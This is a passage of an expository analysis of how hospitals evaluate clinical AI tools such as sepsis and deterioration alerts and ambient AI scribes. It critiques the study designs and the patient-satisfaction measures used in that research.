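Much else also changed. The group trained its clinicians, and the researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness and alerts. According to AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a 2024 notice from an American association of nurse leaders, the group also launched a sepsis alert and a review of patients' deaths. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* adds that the group was still moving its hospitals to Epic's record system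 when it began testing the index in 2023, and planned to finish in October 2024. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author of the study, credited "the partnership around the algorithm", which fairly describes what the study evaluated.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Nobody can observe the death rate a hospital would have had without the system, and study designs differ in how they estimate it.

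In an invented example, 5.0% of patients on some of a hospital's wards die in the year before those wards get an early-warning system, and 4.0% die in the year after. A simple before-and-after comparison attributes the whole one-point drop to the system. This assumes that the death rate would not have changed otherwise, which is often false. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) cites a study of 292 Australian hospitals where deaths were already falling before they introduced rapid-response systems.

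An interrupted time series uses many measurements from before the change, such as several years of monthly death rates, and projects their trend forward. If deaths on these wards had been falling by 0.3 points a year, the projection for the following year is 4.7%, and the system's estimated effect is a reduction of 0.7 points.

A difference-in-differences study adds a group that did not adopt the system. Suppose deaths on the hospital's other wards fell from 5.2% to 4.6% over the same two years. If both sets of wards would otherwise have moved in parallel, the wards with AI would have improved by 0.6 points anyway, and only the remaining 0.4 points are attributable to the system:

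(4.0 − 5.0) − (4.6 − 5.2) = −0.4

| Design | Expected death rate without the system | Actual rate | Fall credited to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple before-and-after | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.0 point |
| Interrupted time series | 4.7% | 4.0% | 0.7 points |
| Difference-in-differences | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.4 points |

If the wards with AI treat 10,000 patients a year, the same deaths could support a claim of 100, 70 or 40 lives saved.

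Researchers can check whether the two sets of wards moved in parallel in earlier years, but they can't prove that the wards would have kept doing so without the system. If the AI wards had already been improving faster by 0.2 points a year, the system would account for only 0.2 points of the improvement. The comparison can also understate the system's benefit, because nurses who rotate between wards may carry new habits to the comparison wards.

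The difference-in-differences estimate is also less precise, because it combines the chance variation in four death rates instead of two. With 10,000 patients in each group in each year, the 95% confidence interval for the simple comparison is a fall of 0.4 to 1.6 points. For difference-in-differences, it runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 0.4. A hospital that published only the simple comparison could truthfully report a statistically significant fall in deaths.

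Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, used a form of time-series analysis to evaluate COMPOSER, a sepsis model that alerts nurses in two emergency departments in San Diego. The study included 6,217 patients with sepsis. After the alerts began, the in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than predicted from the earlier data (interval 0.3 to 3.5). But the study covered 705 days before the alerts and only 145 after, and those 145 days fell in a single winter and early spring. The method cannot separate the effect of the alerts from that of anything else that was different in those months.

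### CHARTwatch and its comparison wards

CHARTwatch, a model that a Toronto hospital developed for its general medicine wards, shows how much a comparison group can change the results. The model runs every hour. *From compute to care* describes the wider set of changes that an interdisciplinary team designed to accompany it. Doctors and the charge nurse received phone alerts about high-risk patients, the list that doctors use to organise their work displayed each patient's risk group, and charge nurses got two emails a day.

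Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) compared the 19 months after the alerts launched on general medicine wards in November 2020 with the 43 months up to June 2020. They made the same comparison for the cardiology, respirology and nephrology units, which had no alerts. The main outcome, the death rate among patients not receiving palliative care, fell from 2.1% to 1.6% on the general medicine wards and from 2.1% to 1.9% on the other units, so the simple difference in differences is 0.3 percentage points.

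Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports a 26% reduction, based on the before-and-after comparison on the general medicine wards alone (relative risk 0.74, interval 0.55 to 1.00). The difference-in-differences estimate is 0.79 (interval 0.50 to 1.24), so the data are compatible with anything from half as many deaths to 24% more.

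The abstract also reports a significant fall in general medicine and no significant fall elsewhere. This contrast is weak evidence that the alerts worked, because the interval for the other units (0.63 to 1.28) easily includes the 0.74 seen in general medicine.

The result for patients who triggered a CHARTwatch alert is more persuasive. Their death rate fell from 10.3% to 7.1%, while the rate among similar patients on the other units hardly changed, from 10.6% to 10.4%. One would expect this pattern if the alerts helped. But only 482 patients became high-risk after the launch, so the fall amounts to roughly 15 fewer deaths than at the old rate.

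The SGEM (2024), a podcast that appraises research in emergency medicine, calculated that the main result would have lost statistical significance if seven patients had had different outcomes. It also points out that the period with alerts fell in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the hospital admitted almost nobody with influenza. Verma and colleagues excluded patients with either infection, but the pandemic changed hospital care for other patients too. Four of the study's authors co-invented CHARTwatch and may acquire a stake in Signal1, the company that bought it.

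Another option is to compare hospital units over the same period, which removes any improvement that all of them share. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of this kind with 2,740 patients in New York. Some units received alerts, while for others the software generated alerts but did not send them. Without earlier data from the same units, a difference in deaths could mean that some units were better to begin with.

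### Kaiser Permanente's staggered roll-out

The largest of these evaluations compared hospitals that already had the system with hospitals still waiting for it. Kaiser Permanente, which both insures and treats patients, introduced its Advance Alert Monitor at 19 hospitals in Northern California between August 2016 and January 2019. Every hour, the model estimates a patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, and it raises an alert when the risk reaches 8%.

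The alerts went to specially trained nurses working remotely, and ward staff never saw them. The remote nurses reviewed the patient's record and, if necessary, contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and called the doctor. Each hospital had rapid-response nurses on duty around the clock who had no regular patients of their own.

Escobar's team also applied the model to old records to find patients who would have triggered an alert if the system had been running. Among 15,487 hospital stays with the system, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of the alert, compared with 20.4% among 28,462 stays without it. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, differences between hospitals and the trend over time, the relative risk was 0.84 (interval 0.78 to 0.90). The team estimated an absolute reduction of 3.8 percentage points among patients with alerts, or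 3.0 deaths per 1,000 ward patients. They estimate that this prevents 520 deaths a year, but 3.0 per 1,000 of the 153,000 yearly stays they cite is about 460.

In the same study, patients who never reached the alert threshold were about as likely to die with the system as without it (relative risk 0.97, interval 0.93 to 1.02). A general improvement in care should have helped at least some of these patients, so the result suggests that the hospitals were not simply getting better at everything. It also suggests that the attention given to flagged patients did not harm the others.

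Other results make it harder to credit the software. The researchers found no consistent change in vital-sign checks or treatments that could explain the lower death rate, and they concede that a broad change in the hospitals' culture may have caused it. At the last six hospitals to turn the system on, deaths after an alert fell from about 20% to 11%, although they had used it for less than four months when the study ended. A warning system is unlikely to do that much so quickly. The patients in those months may have been different, or care may have been improving already, and the statistical adjustment would have had to account for both.

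The programme probably saved lives. But it also included remote nurses, round-the-clock response staff and standard procedures for rescue and palliative care, so we can't tell from the study how much the prediction model contributed. Escobar's team adds that the remote nurses were affordable because 21 hospitals shared them, and that many hospitals may be unable to do the same.

### Patients on either side of a threshold

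Patients who score just below an alert threshold form a comparison group for those who score just above it. If software raises an alert at a score of 65, a patient who scores 66 is probably much like one who scores 64, but staff get an alert only about the first. A sudden jump in outcomes at 65 is therefore probably an effect of the alert. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It can come closer to a randomised trial than a before-and-after study does, because it compares patients in the same wards over the same period.

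*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* applied this design to the Epic Deterioration Index, the score RWJBarnabas uses, on four general medicine units of one academic hospital in 2021 and 2022. Patients' measured characteristics did not change abruptly at the threshold, which supports the comparison. The main outcome was any escalation of care, meaning a call to the rapid-response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The Hospitalist reports that escalations were 10.4 percentage points less common just above the threshold (interval 0.8 to 20.1), and that deaths did not fall.

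The design leaves out most patients. Inside Precision Medicine's *AI tool can predict hospitalized patients at risk of deterioration* reports 963 patients in the main analysis out of 9,938, which is too few to detect a plausible change in deaths. The result also applies only to patients with scores near 65, and the alerts might have a larger or smaller benefit for patients with much higher scores. The comparison would be invalid if staff could move a patient's score across the threshold, for instance by repeating a blood pressure reading when they were worried about someone.

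The two studies of this index also treat opposite changes in calls to the rapid-response team as improvements. At RWJBarnabas, a rise in calls was taken to mean that staff were acting on the alerts. At the academic hospital, where alerts prompted nurses and doctors on the ward to confer, a fall was taken to mean that they had dealt with the problem earlier. Both readings are plausible, so a change in the number of calls can't show by itself whether patients are better off.

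### Credit a system has not earned

Improvements already under way and other changes introduced with the software can affect the results of all these studies. Comparing users with non-users is a further problem when use is voluntary, because the keenest clinicians tend to adopt a tool first and may get better results than their colleagues even without it. Clinicians may also use the tool only for certain patients. Some of Penda's clinical officers skipped the 2024 version of AI Consult when they felt sure of a case, so comparing visits with and without its advice would have meant comparing harder cases with easier ones.

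The main study of TREWS, a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University, has a subtler version of this problem. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the researchers analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

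Everyone in that comparison had an alert, so the study estimates the value of a prompt answer and has no group without the system. Even that estimate is doubtful. Suppose, in another invented case, that answering alerts does nothing at all:

- On well-staffed wards, 600 patients trigger alerts, 10% die, and staff answer 80% of the alerts promptly.
- On overstretched wards, 400 patients trigger alerts, 20% die, and staff answer 30% promptly.

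Overall, 12% of the patients whose alerts are answered promptly die, compared with 17% of the others. This five-point gap is due entirely to differences between the wards. The TREWS researchers adjusted for how ill patients were, but that would not remove a difference in workload. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 commentary, overstates the evidence when it calls the study a trial and says it showed reduced sepsis mortality.

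Clinicians seem to use TREWS much more than most alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 TREWS alerts, 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. These figures make a benefit more plausible but do not measure it.

Changes in diagnosis can create an apparent benefit. Suppose a hospital records sepsis in 1,000 patients a year and 150 of them die (15%). After it introduces an alert, staff look harder for sepsis and record it in another 250 people with milder infections, of whom five die. The death rate is now 155 out of 1,250, or 12.4%, although every patient fared the same as before. Counting deaths among all admitted patients avoids this problem. Researchers can also report how common the diagnosis was in each period, as *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model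 integrated into clinical workflow* does for Epic's sepsis model.

A similar problem arises when researchers count only some deaths. An alert may prompt a doctor to arrange palliative care for a dying patient. In a study like CHARTwatch's, which counts only deaths outside palliative care, that patient could drop out of the count without living longer. This concern is plausible because patients in Kaiser's programme were less likely to die without a referral for palliative care. Kaiser's main outcome, death from any cause within 30 days, avoids most of this problem. Studies that count only deaths in hospital, such as the one at RWJBarnabas, miss patients who go home or to a hospice to die.

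Alerts can also hide their own benefit when they lead to treatment that prevents the predicted event. Suppose software flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would have a cardiac arrest without prompt treatment, and such treatment prevents ten of those arrests. The records will show ten arrests and 90 apparent false alarms, so the measured share of correct alerts will fall from 20% to 10% because the system worked. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model retrained on these records may learn that such patients are at low risk and stop flagging them.

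An alert can also cause the event it predicts. Epic designed the Deterioration Index to predict a group of events that includes a call to the rapid-response team. Where a high score automatically notifies that team, some predictions will be correct only because the alert prompted the call.

### The case for observational studies

Defenders of observational studies usually reply that they are larger, cheaper and closer to ordinary practice than trials, which is largely true. Kaiser's evaluation covered 548,838 ward stays, about 34 times the number of patients in the Taiwanese ECG trial, although some patients may have had more than one stay. It used data the hospitals were already collecting and included everyone who would ordinarily be on those wards. Escobar's team had neither the technical means nor the approval to randomise individual patients.

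Fosset and colleagues add that both the model and clinicians' practice may have changed by the time a conventional trial ends. They recommend that hospitals keep tracking deaths and other outcomes after adoption, but say this tracking works only as a warning system because it has no comparison group.

Including more patients makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove bias, so a large biased study can produce a narrow interval around the wrong number. Pooling studies doesn't remove a bias they share either. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies and finds a 19% lower risk of death with alerts (relative risk 0.81, interval 0.71 to 0.91). If many of those studies credited alerts with improvements that would have happened anyway, the pooled estimate does too.

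Hospitals could also do much more to make ordinary roll-outs informative. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (2026) studied four English hospital organisations, but differences in their patients and in how they had introduced the alerts made the analysis difficult. The paper recommends a public registry of digital alert tools. Anyone comparing hospitals before and after adoption needs to know at least what each one switched on and when.

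A study can be both large and randomised. CONCERN, an early-warning system that analyses nurses' records, was tested in a cluster-randomised trial with 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died on units with the system and 0.95% on the others, one fewer death for every 250 patients. This is stronger evidence than any of the before-and-after studies provide, but a reduction of two fifths is so large that other hospitals should probably expect a smaller one. Another large randomised trial, CoMET, found no improvement in patients' outcomes from a display of AI risk estimates that staff could look at or ignore.

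### VITAL-MD: drawing lots for the order

A hospital group that plans to introduce a system in stages can randomize the order in which its hospitals adopt it. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts with usual care and ends with the system. Kaiser's roll-out came close to this design, but only the first three hospitals adopted the system in random order. Practical considerations determined the order of the rest.

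*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes VITAL-MD, a stepped-wedge trial of the DeepCARS software at four South Korean university hospitals. DeepCARS uses heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature to estimate a patient's risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. The trial ran from April 2025 to March 2026 in five phases of 2.4 months, with a seven-day gap in the data whenever a hospital switched to using the software. The researchers expect to submit the first results in 2027.

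| Order of switching | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | Usual care | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Second hospital | Usual care | Usual care | AI | AI | AI |
| Third hospital | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | AI | AI |
| Fourth hospital | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | AI |

Researchers can compare each hospital's results after the switch with its earlier results and with those of hospitals still waiting in the same phase. If winter raises the number of cardiac arrests everywhere, the increase will also appear at the waiting hospitals. During usual care, the software calculates scores that clinicians can't see, so researchers can identify high-risk patients the same way before and after the switch.

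VITAL-MD should also come closer than Kaiser's study to showing what the software itself adds. The hospitals hired no extra staff, already had rapid-response teams, and set their alert thresholds to produce about as many alerts as before. Staff could ignore the alerts. But the hospitals also trained their nurses and doctors before and after the switch, so Kim and colleagues go a little too far in claiming that the trial isolates the pure effect of the software.

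The main weakness is the small number of hospitals. Four hospitals can switch in only 24 orders, so the draw could easily have put, say, the two best-run hospitals first. The analysis therefore depends heavily on a statistical model, which Kim and colleagues adjust for the small number of hospitals. Two other hospitals that might have taken part had ended their rapid-response systems for financial reasons.

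The trial is also designed to detect a very large effect. Its main outcome is cardiac arrest on the ward among patients who trigger an alert, and the researchers planned for a fall from 6.7% to 4.0%, a reduction of 40%. A non-randomised study of the same software had reported 35% fewer deaths in hospital, but Kaiser's programme, which had extra nurses, reduced deaths by 16%. Under the standard sample-size formula, detecting a 16% reduction in cardiac arrests would take about seven times as many patients as detecting a 40% reduction. A null result would therefore be little evidence against a modest benefit from DeepCARS.

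The definition of cardiac arrest could also distort the results, because it includes only patients who need resuscitation. The protocol lists a recommendation not to resuscitate among the possible responses to an alert. If alerts lead to more do-not-resuscitate orders, recorded arrests could fall while just as many patients die. The researchers are also collecting data on these orders and on deaths from any cause, so readers should be able to check whether this happened.

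Several authors work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS and hosts the trial's database. According to the protocol, VUNO's staff cannot see patients' outcomes until the database is final, and independent statisticians will do the analysis. Other researchers can request the anonymised data from March 2027.

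## What patients report: satisfaction, experience and health

Hospital records show deaths and intensive care admissions, but only patients can report whether the doctor listened or whether they are still in pain. Studies of clinical AI often ask patients whether they approve of the tool itself, in addition to asking about their satisfaction, experience and health.

| Kind of question | Example | Usual score |
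|---|---|---|
| Approval of the tool | How helpful was the AI recording tool during your visit? | Share who found it helpful |
| Experience | Did the doctor listen to you carefully? | Share who answer "yes, definitely" |
| Satisfaction | How likely are you to recommend this doctor? | 1 to 5, often converted to 0 to 100 |
| Reported health | How much pain do you have, and how well can you walk? | Total on a standard questionnaire such as the EQ-5D |

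Only patients who have encountered an AI tool can rate it, so their ratings of it never have a comparison group. Questions about satisfaction, experience and health do not mention AI, so researchers can ask them of any patient, including those who have not encountered the tool.

The scoring method affects how good the results look. Press Ganey surveys, which many American hospitals and clinics use, offer five answers from "very poor" to "very good". *Ambient AI Documentation and Patient Satisfaction in Outpatient Care* (Davis, Davis and colleagues, 2026) converts the answers to 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 and averages them. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) uses the "top-box" score, which is the share of patients who choose the best answer. If 80 patients in 100 answer "very good" and 20 answer "good", the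 average is 95 but the top-box score is 80%.

### Surveys without a comparison group

*Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest surveys about ambient scribes. It analysed answers from 2,202 adults who had a visit with a scribe at Stanford Health Care between May and July 2025. The survey found that 70.1% found the scribe helpful and 73.6% wanted the clinician to use it again, while 18.9% did not. Clinicians had to tell everyone in the room before they started recording, and patients could refuse.

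The survey's response rate was not available. Of the patients who answered, 59.8% were 70 or over and 85.6% said they were interested in new technology. Patients who refused the scribe did not receive the survey. Shah and colleagues did not ask about privacy, trust or the accuracy of the notes, although patients could read their notes online. The survey is good evidence that most patients who accept a scribe and answer a survey about it are content with it.

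*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot in the outpatient clinics of Australia's Gold Coast health service. Clinicians used the scribe in 7,499 consultations, but only 22 patients completed surveys. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) said the clinician spent more time speaking directly with them, and less looking at the screen, than at earlier visits. Thirteen (59%) said the scribe had a positive effect.

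The 22 respondents were not a random sample, since the doctors handed out the survey link themselves and could easily have skipped patients who seemed annoyed. Even if the sample had been random, the true share who noticed more conversation could be anywhere from about 47% to 84%. Memon and colleagues conclude that the technology can improve patients' experience, but 22 answers can't support that conclusion.

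A low response rate probably does not explain all of the enthusiasm. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, 39 of 45 eligible patients answered, and 27 of them (69%) felt that the doctor had focused on them more. But patients in both surveys judged a visit just after learning that a new tool was in use, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

### Scores with and without a scribe

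A more informative test is whether scores on ordinary surveys rise when clinicians start using a scribe. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026) studied 79 clinicians in a Hawaiian medical group who used a scribe for three months. Patients had to consent aloud to the recording, and the researchers did not count how many refused.

Among patients of clinicians who used the scribe for at least 60% of their notes, 92.6% said before the pilot that the clinician definitely listened carefully, and 93.2% said so during it. With 3,393 surveys before and 2,796 during, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.9. Clinicians' average rating of how much undivided attention they gave patients rose from 3.5 to 4.1 out of 5. Patients may not have noticed a difference, or they may already have been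 choosing the highest answer. The pilot surveys also included some visits without the scribe, because the researchers could match surveys to clinicians but not to individual visits.

Davis and colleagues compared scores for 49 clinicians at the University of Rochester before and after they began using a scribe.

| Question (0 to 100) | Before | After | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall assessment of the visit | 93.7 | 95.0 | 0.09 |
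| Concern for the patient's questions or worries | 94.3 | 96.2 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood of recommending the clinician | 94.0 | 94.9 | 0.33 |

The study had no comparison group, and the pattern of use is another reason to doubt that the scribe caused the rise in the score for concern. The score rose by 3.2 points among clinicians who used the scribe for up to half of their visits, but by only 1.8 among those who used it more. If the scribe caused the rise, one would expect heavier users to gain more. The lighter users started from a lower score, so they had more room to improve.

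Kashiouris and colleagues found a larger difference in 14 emergency departments in Virginia. When the clinician used a scribe, 82.0% of patients gave the top score for listening, compared with 76.6% otherwise (5.4 points, interval 2.1 to 8.6). Patients were not significantly more likely to recommend the clinician (77.6% compared with 75.0%). The gap in listening scores was about the same when the researchers compared each clinician's visits with and without the scribe, so it is unlikely to be explained by better listeners adopting the tool first.

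But the clinicians chose which visits to record, and the typical user recorded only about one in six. Kashiouris and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have avoided recording patients who were intoxicated, unable to communicate or in need of rapid treatment. Such patients might well feel less listened to, with or without a scribe. Scores were also higher after longer recordings. The researchers see this as support for an effect of the scribe, but a simpler explanation is that patients like longer conversations.

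### Two randomised studies

Randomisation prevents clinicians from choosing which patients get the tool. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers, tested a chatbot that helps people prepare for a medical appointment. It collects some background, explains what is likely to happen and builds a list of questions for the clinician. The control group used a chatbot built on the same language model but with minimal instructions, and everyone knew they were talking to AI. The study therefore measures the benefit of the structured conversation and cannot show whether a chatbot is better than none.

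Right after the conversation, 73.8% of people who used the structured chatbot felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of the control group. 74.0% were satisfied with the tool, compared with 62.0% of the control group. These differences are large, but the control group returned only 79 surveys, so the rough interval for the difference in satisfaction is 0.4 to 24 percentage points.

Most participants were also missing from the analysis. The researchers randomised 5,960 people, of whom 1,656 started a chat and 802 had an eligible conversation. Those people completed surveys after 460 conversations. The analysis included 46% of the structured chatbot's conversations but 37% of the control chatbot's, so the groups being compared were no longer fully randomised. For example, 35% of the structured chatbot's conversations were about a specialist appointment, compared with 23% of the control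 chatbot's. The gains in preparedness and satisfaction remained after the researchers adjusted for this and other differences.

Tan and colleagues also looked at whether the preparation helped at the appointment. In a follow-up survey two weeks later, only 59 respondents had seen a clinician. About 72% of those with the structured chatbot had raised their prepared topics, compared with 69% of the control group, which had only 13 people.

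Three clinicians rated 272 of the conversations without knowing which chatbot they were judging. They found the structured conversations more comprehensive, but their ratings did not clearly match the patients' ratings. Tan and colleagues conclude that satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality. They tested only for a correlation above 0.30, so a weaker one is possible, but patients' ratings would still be a poor guide to the quality of the advice.

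The other study, *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested OrthoPilot at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai. OrthoPilot uses a language model to search a patient's records and the medical literature, then recommends diagnoses, treatments and rehabilitation plans for the doctor to review. The researchers randomly assigned 8,240 patients with bone, joint and muscle conditions to care with or without it. At discharge, 7,824 of them (95%) answered a questionnaire, the highest response rate in any of these studies.

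| Share of patients reporting a positive experience | Without OrthoPilot | With OrthoPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate information | 56% | 66% |
| Clear explanations | 53% | 63% |
| Understanding of medical terms | 49% | 57% |
| Guidance on rehabilitation after discharge | 52% | 61% |

Ratings of the staff's attitude, patience and respect for patients' wishes did not differ significantly. This pattern is plausible because software that drafts discharge documents and rehabilitation plans should improve the information patients receive more than the way staff treat them. If patients had simply been impressed that the hospital was using AI, they would probably have rated everything higher.

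The size of the effect is less certain than the number of patients suggests. With about 3,900 people in each group, a rise from 56% to 66% would have a P value far below 0.001, but Li and colleagues report it only as below 0.05. A value just below 0.05 would be typical of groups of 200 or 300, so the percentages may come from fewer patients, or the test may have detected other changes in the answers.

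The same doctors also seem to have treated both groups, since 42 of them rated their workload under both conditions. They would have known which patients had OrthoPilot and might have explained more to those patients. Li and colleagues do not report whether the patients knew. They also did not ask patients about pain or movement in the months after discharge, the outcomes that matter most after a hip fracture or spinal surgery.

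### Telling patients that AI wrote the message

When patients know that AI is involved, their ratings reflect their opinion of AI as well as the quality of the care. Two experiments separated these effects by varying a message's text and label independently.

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in late 2023, and 1,455 of its 2,511 members (58%) answered. Respondents read replies to hypothetical patients' messages, written either by doctors or by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Some replies were labelled as written by a human or by AI, regardless of who had written them, and others had no label. On a five-point scale, respondents' satisfaction was 0.30 points higher for replies written by AI than for those written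 by doctors, and 0.13 points lower for replies labelled as AI's than for those labelled as a human's.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, found the same pattern among 1,454 Americans recruited online. Each participant read one real question from a medical forum and one answer to it, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5.

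| Who wrote the answer | Participants told that a doctor wrote it | Participants told that a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The text mattered about three times as much as the label. However, the analysis included 978 people who had read the doctor label and only 476 who had read the chatbot label. Ruben and colleagues excluded people who could not correctly name the stated author, so many may have missed or disbelieved the chatbot label. If so, the figures apply only to people who noticed it, and the label's average effect on all readers would be smaller.

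Most other research on AI's empathy leaves out disclosure. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a 2025 review, notes that nearly all the studies it covers hid the author from the raters. Authorship is also less clear-cut in real clinics than in the experiments. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI's drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. When Duke's participants ranked five ways of disclosing AI, the most popular described a message written by the doctor "with the support of automated tools".

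Patients may react similarly to AI scribes. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a fictional doctor. When the description mentioned that the doctor used AI for administrative work, trust fell from 3.88 to 3.66 out of 5, and willingness to book an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.32.

These reactions are small, but so are the gains that scribes might bring. One step on a five-point scale equals 25 points on a 100-point scale, so Duke's label effect of 0.13 corresponds to about 3 points, more than any of the three overall rises at Rochester. The comparison is rough because the questions and settings differ. Still, a clinic's scores could stay flat because patients like the extra attention but dislike the AI.

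Cavalier and colleagues argue for disclosure anyway, because patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from. That seems right, and a drop of 0.13 points is small enough to accept.

### Why satisfaction scores rarely move

Most patients already give the best possible answer, so their scores cannot rise. In a hypothetical example, 100 patients rate their doctor without a scribe, and a scribe then improves every visit by enough to raise any answer below the best by one step.

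| Answer | Points | Without the scribe | With the scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 100 | 80 patients | 95 patients |
| Good | 75 | 15 patients | 5 patients |
| Fair | 50 | 5 patients | 0 patients |
| Average score | | 93.75 | 98.75 |

All 100 patients had a better visit, but the average rises by only 5 points instead of 25, because 80 of them were already giving the highest answer. If the doctor uses the scribe in half of the visits, and only half of those patients notice a difference, the average rises by 1.25 points, to 95.0. A study would need about 1,600 answers in each group to detect that rise reliably. Rochester's overall score rose by almost exactly this much, so its data are as consistent with a worthwhile improvement hidden by the scale as with no effect.

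Because scores near the ceiling have plenty of room to fall, an unchanged score is fairly good evidence that patients did not find their visits much worse, though it could miss an improvement. In Hawaii, a fall of more than about 0.7 points is unlikely. Only about half of the control group gave positive answers to OrthoPilot's questionnaire, so it had no ceiling problem, which may be one reason its scores changed.

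Some tools, such as AI Consult in Kenya, are invisible to patients and have no obvious way to affect their satisfaction. Many influences on satisfaction are also beyond any tool's control. The review *Elements of patient satisfaction* identified 43 elements related to satisfaction, 18 of them patient characteristics such as age, income and illness. If a clinic's mix of patients changes, its scores can change even if care stays the same.

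Surveys that leave out people who decline the tool make approval look higher than it is. If a clinic offers an AI scribe to 1,000 patients, 100 refuse, and 700 of the other 900 would want it again, a survey of those 900 would show 78% approval. But only 70% of the patients offered the scribe used it and would want it again.

### Does satisfaction track health?

A well-known American study suggests that satisfied patients may fare worse. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 adults to compare the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied. The most satisfied had 8.8% higher health spending, 12% higher odds of a hospital admission and a 26% higher risk of death (confidence interval 5% to 53%), but slightly lower odds of visiting an emergency department.

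One possible explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and treatments, some of which do harm. But the study was observational, so it cannot show that satisfaction or extra treatment caused the deaths. *Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012) offers several methodological reasons why the link might be spurious. Brenda Sirovich, a physician quoted in the online discussion *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, was concerned that the difference in deaths was much larger than the differences in more immediate outcomes. If unnecessary hospital care were killing satisfied patients, one would expect admissions to differ by more than 12%.

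A serious illness could also produce the link. Two people may report the same general health, but the one with a dangerous heart condition sees a cardiologist every month, comes to like them, spends more and is more likely to die. It is hard to adjust for that difference using survey answers. Health can also affect satisfaction directly. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* used later data from the same national survey, covering 10,157 adults, and found higher satisfaction both among people in better health and among people who spent more.

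Other evidence links good ratings to better results. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes a study of major surgery in which Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, spent $2,698 less per patient over 30 days at hospitals that patients rated highly. Much of the saving came from fewer readmissions and less care after discharge. Ruben and colleagues cite many studies in which empathic communication improved patients' health.

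These findings can all be true. The surgical study compared hospitals, and a well-staffed hospital may have both more satisfied patients and fewer complications. Fenton and colleagues compared individuals, whose satisfaction may depend on how ill they are and how often they see a doctor. Neither study shows what happens to patients' health when software raises satisfaction, and a manager cannot learn from a comparison of hospitals whether buying an AI scribe would reduce readmissions.

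According to *Patient satisfaction, patients leaving hospital against medical advice and mortality*, patient surveys make up 25% of a hospital's score in an American programme that pays hospitals for performance. An AI scribe that improved patients' ratings of how well clinicians listen could therefore increase a hospital's income without improving anyone's health.

### Better questions for patients

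A sound patient measure for clinical AI would begin with patients' reports of their own health. Patients would fill in the same standard questionnaire before treatment and again when the treatment has had time to work, which might be two weeks for an infection and six months for a new hip. Researchers would compare their answers with those of similar patients treated without the tool, preferably with patients assigned to the two groups at random.

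Questions about experience should cover things the tool could plausibly change and leave room for improvement. For example, a clinic could ask patients a few days after the visit which medicine they were told to stop and when they should come back, then compare the answers with the record. Many patients who rate their doctor "very good" would get one of these wrong, so a scribe or a clearer discharge letter would have room to improve the results.

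Evaluators should score approval of the tool separately and report how many people refused it and why. Clinicians who do not know which patients had the tool should also check a sample of the notes or advice, because Tan and colleagues' results suggest that patients' ratings would not reveal poor quality.

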